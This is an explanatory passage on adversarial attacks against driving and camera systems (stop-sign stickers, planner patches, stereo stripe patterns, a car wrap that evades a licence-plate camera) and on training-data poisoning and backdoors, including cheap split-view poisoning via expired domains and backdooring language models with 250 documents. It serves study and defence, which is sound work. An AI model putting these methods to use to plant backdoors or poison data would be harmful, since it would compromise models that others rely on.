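Distance weakens the attack even more. Suppose a stop sign 76 centimetres wide is 76 pixels across in a camera's picture at 10 metres, so each pixel covers one square centimetre. At 40 metres the sign is only 19 pixels across, and each pixel covers 16 square centimetres. Suppose also that the attacker has printed a checkerboard of one-centimetre squares, alternately slightly lighter and darker than the original paint. At 40 metres each pixel averages eight lighter squares with eight darker ones, so the camera records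 the original colour and the pattern has no effect.

In 2017, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth photographed printed adversarial images from different distances and angles, and a trained network still classified most of the pictures correctly. They concluded that makers of self-driving cars need not worry about adversarial examples.

### Designing a sticker for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok soon showed that this conclusion was premature. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views instead of one that works in a single photograph:

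p* = arg max over p of the average of L(f(t(p)), y), with t drawn at random from T.

Here p is the printed pattern, T is a collection of changes in distance, angle and lighting, and t(p) is the picture a camera would take after one of those changes. As before, f is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss. An attacker who wants the model to miss a sign replaces L with a measure of how unsure the model is that any sign is there.

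The attack program picks a random view, calculates how the pattern would look in it, and works out which changes to the picture would raise the loss. Resizing, rotating and dimming are simple arithmetic, so the program can carry the gradient back through them to the pattern's colours. It adjusts those colours slightly and picks another view. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) rotates, shifts, resizes and shears its patches at random, using one random view per step and relying on the large number of steps to average over views.

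Suppose that lowering a classifier's "stop sign" score by 0.5 changes the label. A fine pattern lowers it by 1.0 at 10 metres, 0.2 at 20 metres and nothing at 40 metres, an average of 0.4. A coarse pattern lowers it by 0.6 at all three distances. An attacker who optimises for 10 metres alone, as in an ordinary pixel attack, would choose the fine pattern, which fails at 20 and 40 metres. With EOT, the attacker optimises the average across distances and so would choose the coarse pattern, which works at all three.

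Coarse patterns are easier to see, so physical attackers usually drop the limit of 8 steps per value. Instead, they confine the change to a small area, such as a sticker, and allow it to have any colour. EOT accounts only for the conditions in T, so a sticker optimised for dry daylight might fail in rain or under headlights.

### From the first stop signs to a real car

In the best-known early experiment, released in 2017 and published in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white rectangles on a stop sign. They designed the rectangles to look like ordinary graffiti and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. The classifier they tested labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

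That classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car must first find the sign using an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in a scene and labels each box. Detectors are harder to fool because they consider many overlapping boxes, and the attacker has to suppress every box that contains the sign. By 2018, Eykholt's group and others had designed posters and stickers that made research detectors miss stop signs in many frames.

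All these models were the researchers' own or freely available. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Without access to the car's sign-reading model, the researchers altered speed-limit signs so that people would be less likely to notice the changes. The signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving. Later studies of commercial systems also tended to test a single car model, which some did not name, so they did not show whether other cars shared the weakness.

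### Four commercial cars and three published attacks

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. They used the three published "hiding" attacks, which try to stop a car from noticing a real sign, that had already transferred between AI models in the physical world. These were RP2 from Eykholt's group, SIB by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and FTE by Jia and colleagues (2022).

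None of the carmakers publishes its model, so the team prepared the attacks on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. YOLO v5 finds and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels them. The team ran three attacks on each surrogate, producing six altered versions each of a STOP sign and a 25 mph sign.

The tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, with a light meter to keep conditions similar. In each run, the attack succeeded if the car did not display the correct sign to the driver.

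An attack could work every time against certain commercial sign-reading functions, which made them more vulnerable to transferred attacks than the research models in earlier papers. But this success did not extend across car models and types of sign, and the overall success rate was much lower than the team had expected from earlier work. FTE's inventors had reported success against a commercial car in a 2022 paper, but the attack did not generally work on the cars tested here.

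The four models represent about a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, so the low overall success rate is informative. But a car that resisted these attacks may still be insecure, because the study used attacks designed years earlier for other models. An attacker who bought the car could run many trials and adapt the sticker to it. Poor light might also have raised or lowered the success rate.

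Drivers cannot tell from the study which car is vulnerable. Wang and colleagues informed the companies and, to protect the affected manufacturer, listed five models, only four of which they had tested.

### How a car's memory changes the result

Part of the gap between research models and commercial cars seems to come from a feature the team did not expect, which they call spatial memorisation. They showed a car a STOP sign for one second, hid it and waited a minute, and the car still had the sign in memory. It stores the sign's type and position until the sign no longer matters, for instance because the car has driven past it. The team found this feature to be common in commercial systems.

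The feature keeps a stop sign in the car's memory if a lorry blocks the view a moment after the camera saw it. A hiding attack therefore has to work during the whole approach. If the car recognises the sign even briefly from far away, hiding it in nearer frames achieves nothing.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an approach divided into two stretches of road. A hiding attack fails completely in the first stretch and works perfectly in the second:

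| | First stretch | Second stretch | Average at model level | Result for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real sign | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Making a false sign appear | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Most earlier papers reported the average, which is 50%. But the car stores the sign in the first stretch, so the attack never succeeds against the system. Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. The false sign appears in the second stretch, the car stores it, and the attack always succeeds.

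The team's new measures of success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, extend this reasoning to a full approach. They divide the road into stretches of length v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. A hiding attack must succeed in every stretch where the car could memorise the sign, and an appearing attack needs to succeed in only one. If the results in different stretches were independent, the chances for m stretches would be

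P(hide) = h₁ × h₂ × … × h_m

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − a_m),

where h and a are the success rates of the two kinds of attack in each stretch. When both kinds have the same rates, hiding can never be the easier one. A product of fractions cannot exceed the smallest of them, and the chance of at least one success cannot be less than the largest. With a rate of 50% in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%.

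Suppose a car approaches a stop sign from 60 metres away at 25 mph, about 11 metres per second, and needs 0.2 seconds to memorise it. The approach contains about 27 stretches of that length. If the stretches were independent, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of them, a high average, would have about a 6% chance of hiding it throughout. To succeed in nine approaches out of ten, it would need to hide the sign in about 99.6% of stretches. Real results are less extreme because neighbouring stretches look alike, so an attack that works in one will often work in the next.

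Wang and colleagues used the new measures to reassess earlier work. They report that white-box attacks succeeded about 56% of the time at the model level but about 7% at the system level. Attackers rarely have white-box access to a car. Hiding attacks transferred from a surrogate model succeeded about 13% of the time at the system level, which was also much lower than expected.

The choice of measure also affects which attacks researchers consider an improvement. Some design changes raised success by more than 20 percentage points at the model level but by only about one point at the system level. EOT has a similar weakness, because it maximises an average over views, while hiding a sign from a car with memory depends on the stretch of the approach where the attack works least well. An attacker who knew about the memory would optimise for that stretch. None of the three published attacks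 did this, so an adaptive attacker could achieve a higher system-level success rate.

### Patches against models that plan the car's path

A sign reader is one of many components in a car, and its mistakes may never affect steering or braking. End-to-end driving planners are a more direct target because they turn camera images into the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four such planners, all research models, using recorded traffic scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark.

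Each planner uses the camera images to score a fixed set of candidate paths, then chooses the highest-scoring one. One planner has 16,384 candidates. No separate check removes a dangerous path after the choice. If the best safe path scores 0.52 and a path into the car ahead scores 0.49, an attacker needs to shift the difference by only a little over 0.03 to make the planner choose the second path.

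The group's attack, DERAIL, raises a measure of dangerous driving that increases with rapid forward movement, sideways drift and sudden changes of speed. An earlier attack, DP-Attacker, instead maximised the planner's own training loss. With the same pixel budget and number of steps, DP-Attacker raised one planner's collision rate from 1.0% to 21.0%, while DERAIL raised it to 38.4%.

The group tested DERAIL in two forms. The digital version changes each pixel value from the front camera by at most 8/255 and recomputes the changes for every frame. The patch version uses a single printed-style image for all scenes, scaled to cover half of a nearby vehicle's outline. A program pasted the patch into the recorded images, and it was never physically printed. Both versions assume the attacker has full knowledge of the planner. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planner's chosen path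 would cause a collision that was the planner's fault.

| Planner | Digital attack: before → after | Patch: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The two tests had different rates without an attack, which suggests that their scenes differed, so the increases are more informative than the final rates. The patches raised the rates much less than the digital attack did, and hardly at all for GTRS-DP. A patch is one fixed picture that has to work in every street and on every vehicle, while the digital attack can adapt to each frame.

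The paper also reports attack success rates of 51% to 69% for the patches, but a patch with a random texture scored 42% to 55% and barely changed the collision rate. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of danger, and the collision rate is a better one.

The digital attack is stronger but less realistic, because the attacker would have to intercept the camera's video inside the car. Anyone with that access may have easier ways to cause a crash. Computing the changes took one to two seconds on an ordinary graphics card, which is too slow for live video. The patch took 10 to 15 minutes to prepare, but an attacker would need to prepare it only once.

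In a recorded scene, a planner cannot correct itself. In real traffic, the car would plan again a moment later from a slightly different position, and an emergency braking system might step in. These figures therefore describe weaknesses in the planners, and cars that use them could crash much less often than the figures suggest. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding a safety check after the scoring step and before the car follows the chosen path, so that rejecting dangerous paths doesn't depend on the planner alone.

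### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

Some attacks on a car's vision need no gradients and no model. A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two pictures taken side by side, much as a person can by looking through one eye and then the other. A nearby object shifts a long way between the pictures, and a distant one hardly moves. If the shift is d pixels, the distance is

Z = f × B ÷ d,

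where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a gap of 12 centimetres, f × B is 84. An object that shifts by 12 pixels is 7 metres away, and one that shifts by 6 pixels is 14 metres away.

To find the shift d, the software takes a small piece of the left picture and looks along the same row of the right picture for the best match. Repeating patterns make this ambiguous. If the back of a van 7 metres away has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software finds good matches at shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels, which correspond to distances of 10.5, 7 and 5.25 metres.

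The software may still choose correctly when a match is ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that a patch with a simple repeated pattern had almost no effect, giving an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. The paper therefore used optimisation to design the intervals in the pattern.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, controlled the error with simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. They traced the weakness to the way cameras turn a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. When several matches are nearly tied, small effects from either source can decide which one the software picks. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

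The two results concern different patterns and set-ups, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that repetition alone is not enough and that the attacker has to choose a pattern to suit the camera. The later group tested more widely and found the weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, two commercial cameras and a system that combines stereo vision with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The deep-learning models were vulnerable even though they might have been expected to avoid an ambiguity in a hand-written matching rule.

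The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle at a controlled site. The system behind the vehicle judged part of it to be closer than it was. Projecting the pattern for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving program, and in simulation the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

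Existing defences did not stop the attack. The group's own defence measures how similar the competing matches are and suppresses depth estimates when the matches are almost equally good. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, prefers this to training models on more examples of misleading stripes because it deals with the cause of the error.

### A wrapped Toyota and a licence-plate camera

Road users may also want to fool cameras that watch them. Flock sells American police departments cameras that photograph passing vehicles and check their number plates against databases. Its software also records features such as a car's make, colour and roof rack. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

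The pattern came from a program that generates a design, tests it against object detectors and adjusts it whenever they still recognise the object. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that, according to Swearingen, the program had run about 31 million tests and could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried. These detectors stood in for the camera's own, so the drive past the camera tested whether the pattern would transfer to it.

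Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) reports that the camera recorded the Yaris as usual but its detection software logged nothing. The pattern did not cover the number plate, because hiding a plate is illegal. The wheels caused difficulty. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) notes that this was a single test and that Donut Media, the video producer that worked with Swearingen, had not yet released its footage.

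Donut Media's test turned out to be less impressive than the first reports suggested. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) gives the results in three steps:

| Condition of the Yaris | What the camera did |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the bodywork | Still detected the car, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Pattern on the bodywork and windows | Failed to trigger |

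Swearingen said that the camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75%, so the pattern had to lower that confidence by more than 15 points. It did so only when it also covered the windows and blocked the driver's view through them. Covering the windows enlarges the pattern, but it also hides glass and other features that help to identify a car. Without a plain wrap over the same areas for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the computer-generated design.

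The test therefore shows only that one camera failed to trigger for one car with its windows covered, not how often the wrap would work on other cameras, in other light or on another car. Neither Carscoops nor Cluley reports a response from Flock. The company could presumably photograph the pattern and train its detector on it, and Cluley writes that Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns offline to prevent this. People can also recognise the car at once, including any police officer looking for it.

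### How much danger on the road the evidence supports

In the commercial sign tests, an attack counted as successful if the sign's symbol was missing from the driver's display. The driver could still see the STOP sign through the windscreen, so in a car that only informs the driver, the attack removes a reminder. The attack is more dangerous when the car sets its own speed from the signs or when the driver has stopped paying attention, but the tests did not measure what happens in those cases.

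Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can also cover it or take it down, which works on every car and on people. A sticker's one advantage is that human drivers see a normal sign, so nobody may report it for weeks. But it would affect only some cars, and the attacker would have to find out which. An attacker with a particular victim in mind could buy the same model of car and practise, but the three published attacks would be of little use to someone who wanted to cause accidents at random.

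False signs deserve more concern than hidden ones. A car's memory makes hiding a sign harder but makes a false sign more effective. The four-car study tested only hiding, so its low success rates do not show that cars would resist a poster that makes them see a stop sign on an open road. In the stereo-camera test, half a second of false distance readings was enough to make the system brake, which supports this concern. Rampazzi warns that an unexpected hard stop could endanger the vehicles behind.

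Researchers carried out all the attacks on sign readers, planners and stereo cameras described here. The car wrap comes closest to use by a real adversary, because Swearingen wants to avoid tracking and designed the pattern for others who want the same. Its main effect would be a gap in a police database rather than an accident, although covering the side windows would make the car more dangerous to drive.

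A fence with evenly spaced slats can confuse the stereo-matching software in the same way, according to the University of Florida, so carmakers have a reason to fix the weakness even if no attacker projects a checkerboard onto a van.

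## Poisoned training images and hidden triggers

A sticker that keeps a model from detecting a stop sign exploits a weakness in a model trained on untampered data. An attacker who can alter the training data doesn't need to find a weakness, because they can teach the model to respond to a sticker they choose.

### From a list of web addresses to a working model

Conceptual Captions, or CC3M, is a dataset of about 3.3 million captioned photographs that Google released in 2018. The release contains only a list of web addresses, each with a caption that a program took from the web page, so users have to download the photographs from the original websites. A laboratory might use them to train a model that matches pictures with text and then publish the model. The online shop in the earlier examples might then adapt that model to sort its products, and an attacker could interfere at every stage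 of this process.

| Stage | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Websites publish photographs | Post altered photographs with chosen captions and wait for collection |
| Maintainers publish the list | Change captions or addresses, as an insider |
| A laboratory downloads the photographs | Take over a web address and serve a different picture |
| The laboratory or a contractor trains the model | Add poisoned copies, or edit the weights directly |
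| The shop downloads and adapts the model | Upload a tampered model to a public collection |

How an attacker poisons the training data depends on the aim. The crudest aim is to lower the model's accuracy on everything, as in the 2008 attack on spam filters. Large networks tolerate much random mislabelling, so this usually takes a lot of poisoned data, and the owner will notice the damage when testing the model.

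An attacker can also try to change a model's answer for one chosen input, such as a particular photograph of an e-cigarette, without changing its other answers. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that such attacks are easy when 1% of the training data is poisoned. When less is poisoned, the answer is much harder to change for some inputs than for others.

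A backdoor is more flexible because it works on any input that contains the trigger. The attacker can decide years later which picture to add the trigger to, and the model passes its tests until then.

### How BadNets plants a trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors in image classifiers. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a network. The customer specifies the network's design and tests the result on photographs the company has never seen. Because the design is fixed, the company cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to hide the backdoor in the weights.

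Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. They copied a random share of the training images, lit that pixel in each copy, and labelled the copy as the next digit up, so a 3 was labelled "4". Then they trained a network on the originals and the copies. It mislabelled 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on the originals. It gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger.

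The three-number classifier from the first section shows why the customer's test misses this. Add a fourth number for the corner pixel:

s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + w·x₄.

In clean photographs x₄ is always 0, so its weight w doesn't affect any answer, and no test on clean photographs, however large, can reveal it. Training on poisoned photographs of e-cigarettes with x₄ = 1 and the label "pen" pushes w down to, say, −5. The photograph that scored 0.5 before still scores 0.5, but with the corner lit it scores −4.5 and is labeled "pen".

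Something similar happened in the real networks. The digit network developed filters in its first layer that responded to the trigger. A second network, which classified American traffic signs, had groups of neurons in a late layer that were active only when the trigger was present.

The traffic-sign triggers were about the size of a Post-it note and showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. With the yellow square, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They did not need to optimise the sticker for distance and lighting, because the network had already learned to respond to it.

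The backdoor also survived retraining, though it was weaker. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The retrained network labelled 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. Multiplying the weights that fed the trigger neurons by 20 before release lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, a drop that a careful user might notice.

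### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looks through a BadNets training set will find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label poisoning instead uses images that appear correctly labelled. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) introduced the method for image classifiers and showed that an attacker can poison a dataset without any single example looking suspicious.

The attack relies on features, the numbers that a network's later layers compute to summarise a picture. Suppose the e-cigarette seller wants one photograph, t, to pass as a pen. The seller takes an ordinary photograph of a pen, b, and searches for

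p = arg min over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where φ(x) is the list of features. The first part pulls the features towards those of the e-cigarette, and the second keeps the visible picture close to the pen. The number β sets the balance between them.

Shop staff see a pen and correctly label it "pen". If a network used only two features, ordinary pens might lie around (1, 7), the e-cigarette photograph at (8.5, 1.5) and the poisoned pen at (8.4, 1.6). When the shop retrains, the network can fit the poisoned pen only by extending the "pen" region to cover that point, and the region will probably also include the nearby e-cigarette photograph. The seller then uploads that photograph unaltered.

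The method works best when the shop computes the features with a publicly available network and retrains only the last layer. If the shop trains the whole network from scratch, the features change, and the two pictures may no longer have similar features.

### Attacker and victim as a two-level problem

In general, the attacker chooses a set of poisoned examples P, and the victim then trains on the clean data D together with P:

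P* = arg min over P of A(θ*(P)),

where θ*(P) = arg min over θ of the sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over all (x, y) in D ∪ P.

The second line is ordinary training. In the first line, A measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. To target one chosen input, the attacker sets A to the loss on that input with the attacker's label. For a backdoor, A is the average loss, with the attacker's label, over many pictures that carry the trigger. An attacker who wants to ruin accuracy sets A to the negative loss on clean pictures.

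The best poisoned image is easy to find when the victim model is very simple. Suppose a model gives each photograph one number, with pens at 1, 2 and 3 and e-cigarettes at 7, 8 and 9, and training sets the dividing line halfway between the two averages, at 5. The attacker can add one training image labeled "pen" with any value v from 0 to 10. This moves the line to ((6 + v)/4 + 8)/2, which is largest at v = 10. The line is then at 6, so an e-cigarette at 5.5 is classified as a pen.

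A neural network has no such formula, so the attacker must train a model to learn the effect of P. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, needed roughly 100 hours of graphics-card time for each model they trained on CC3M. At that rate, trying 1,000 versions of P would take about 100,000 hours. Computing a gradient instead requires tracing the effect of each poisoned pixel through every update of the weights, and their training runs had nearly 90,000 updates. The attacker also seldom knows the victim's settings or the order in which the training program will process the images.

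Attackers therefore simplify the problem. BadNets skips the outer problem by fixing a trigger and a label, and training teaches the model to link them. The clean-label formula replaces A with feature matching on a surrogate model. Other attacks simulate only a few steps of the victim's training.

Optimising the trigger matters most when little of the training data is poisoned. *TooBad* (2026) reports that, in tests on image generators, an optimised trigger worked 68.4% of the time with 0.2% of the data poisoned and 93% of the time with 1%, while the older methods never worked in that range. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares many attacks and defences, reports that the choice of which images to poison also matters more when the poisoned fraction is low.

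### Buying expired web addresses

Until 2023, most research assumed that an attacker could somehow get poisoned images into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed a cheap way to do it. Datasets like CC3M are released as fixed lists of captions and image addresses. When the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve any picture from those addresses, though they cannot change the captions. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because people who download the dataset later get different pictures from the ones its maintainers saw.

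| Dataset | Photographs listed | On expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

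To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests, which they answered with an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack. In CC3M they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

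They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Since they could not write captions, they chose purchasable pictures whose captions already contained the words they needed. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed the label of a chosen image in 60% of cases, though this figure is rough because it comes from ten target categories. In a second test, replacing the same number of pictures made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

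The researchers asked the maintainers to publish a SHA-256 hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel does. Six datasets now include these hashes, among them CC3M and LAION-400M. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. When this check is turned on, the tool discards any picture that has changed.

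Rejecting pictures whose fingerprints have changed stops the attack but also throws away many good ones. Of CC3M's 3.3 million photographs, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Websites had probably just resized or re-saved most of the rest. A looser fingerprint would accept such changes, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to match it.

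Hashes also don't protect against poison that was already in the data when the maintainers collected it. Wikipedia, for example, takes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimate that someone who edited each English article just before it was due to be copied could get changes into the snapshot for 6.5% of them, even if volunteers soon reverted the edits.

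### A few pictures among millions

An attacker can compromise the models that laboratories train on such lists by poisoning very little of the data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Training makes the two outputs similar when a picture and a caption belong together. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

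Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP by adding a chosen picture to the training data several times, each time with a different caption that mentioned the label they wanted, such as "basketball". Training can bring a mismatched picture and caption together by changing how the model represents either one. The attacker wants the picture's representation to change, and pairing the picture with many different captions makes that the easier solution.

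With three poisoned examples among CC3M's 3 million, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. A backdoor required more poisoned examples. With 300, or 0.01% of the data, a small checkerboard patch in the corner of a picture triggered the backdoor about half the time. Earlier clean-label backdoors in ordinary classifiers had required poisoning about 1% of the data. Larger models were easier to backdoor, and the attack never worked on a network with 1 million parameters but worked consistently on one with 30 million.

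### Whether the number or the fraction matters

A larger dataset makes an attack harder if it must poison a fixed fraction of the data, but not if it needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping 300 poisoned pictures and varying the clean data from 50,000 to 3 million examples. The backdoor stayed about equally strong. With only 75 poisoned pictures, it kept its strength at up to a million clean examples but weakened at two and three million. Extra clean data therefore seems to make little difference once there are enough poisoned pictures.

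Language models show the same pattern on a larger scale. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

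The toy classifier suggests a reason. The corner pixel is never lit in clean photographs, so training on them never moves w back towards zero, however many there are. Real networks don't follow this exactly, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

When poison affects ordinary inputs, clean data does counteract it, so the poisoned fraction matters more. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that as the poisoned fraction ε grew, language models became worse at predicting clean text, following an approximate power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a. They proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the exponent a should generally be 2. A little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is flat near the best weights, so the damage grows only with the square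 of ε. Halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. The researchers attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the information.

Some evidence doesn't fit a simple division between backdoors and everything else. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that made a language model bring up Catholicism. In it, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the result depended on the percentage. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives limits on a backdoor's success that depend on the poisoned fraction. Many experiments cannot show whether the number or the fraction matters, because they vary the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), for example, more poison made attacks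 on CLIP more successful, but the number and the fraction rose together.

Controlled experiments suggest that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned images than on their share of the training set. A laboratory that expands its dataset from 3 million images to 400 million therefore can't count on the added clean images to stop a trigger from working.

### Reconstructing the trigger

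A company that downloads a finished model usually cannot inspect the training data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in such models. From 2020, research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

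The most successful method was trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to the trigger. For each label y, the detector takes some clean pictures and looks for the smallest patch that turns them all into y:

min over m and p of the average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), y) + λ|m|.

Here p is the pattern and m is a mask that sets where it covers the picture. The last term penalises large patches. If nine labels each need a patch of about 60 pixels and the tenth needs only 4, the tenth probably has a backdoor.

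The teams made this search much faster. Scanning one object detector took about 50 hours with existing tools and a few hundred seconds with a program called ODSCAN. Reese and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a backdoor detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. In seven rounds with image classifiers and object detectors, the best inversion methods scored between 0.86 and 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

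Those scores are less reassuring outside a contest, because about half of the models in some TrojAI collections had backdoors, while very few models on a public website probably do. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 1,000 downloaded models included 10 backdoored models, it would correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag 99.

Some false alarms come from what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat a patch of grass as a sign of a cow. The detector then finds a small, powerful "trigger" that nobody planted, though an attacker could still use it.

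Attackers can defeat inversion by choosing a trigger that is not a small patch, such as a colour filter over the whole picture, although some TrojAI detectors also handled filters. They can also disrupt the search for the trigger. An ordinary backdoor responds to patterns close to the trigger, so gradients can guide the search towards it. GRASP, an attack that one of the TrojAI teams developed, changes how the model responds to those nearby patterns so that gradients no longer lead to the trigger, but the trigger still works.

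A weaker backdoor can also be harder to find. Four detectors scored perfectly on language models whose triggers nearly always worked. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, less reliable triggers barely affected most detectors.

TrojAI's other main method, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small networks when the detector has similar models for comparison, but it performs worse on larger models.

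### Watching the network's inner activity

Gu and colleagues found neurons that respond only to the trigger, which suggests another test. A defender with the training data can run every picture labelled "speed limit" through the network and record the activity of its inner layers. Real speed-limit signs should form one group and stop signs with a yellow square another, because the network uses different features to give them the same label. The defender can then remove the second group and retrain the network.

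The same idea can work while a model is in use. One TrojAI team trained a program on 288 sign-reading networks, half of them backdoored. The program compares the activity each new picture causes in a network with the activity caused by 300 reference pictures, and corrects anything abnormal. On backdoored test networks, triggers then worked 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 96%. In a separate test, using reference pictures from a different subject area raised the triggers' success rate from about 18% to 29%.

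An attacker who controls the training can hide from this kind of analysis. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes the Wasserstein backdoor, which trains a second model to produce triggers that make poisoned images look normal in the victim model's inner layers, so they no longer form a separate group. A dishonest contractor hired to train the model could do this, but not someone whose only access is through an expired domain they bought to supply poisoned images.

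### Filtering the data

Laboratories that collect their own data can check it for poison before training. Many filters use an outlier score, which measures how unusual a picture's features are compared with those of its nearest neighbours. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) applied such scores to CC3M, a dataset not known to have been poisoned. The scores flagged worthless pictures, such as notices that an image was no longer available, and a picture of a birthday cake that had become a trigger by accident. The researchers recovered the trigger's pattern from their own CLIP model and from a public one trained on a larger dataset from the same family, so a trigger can spread into widely used models without any attacker.

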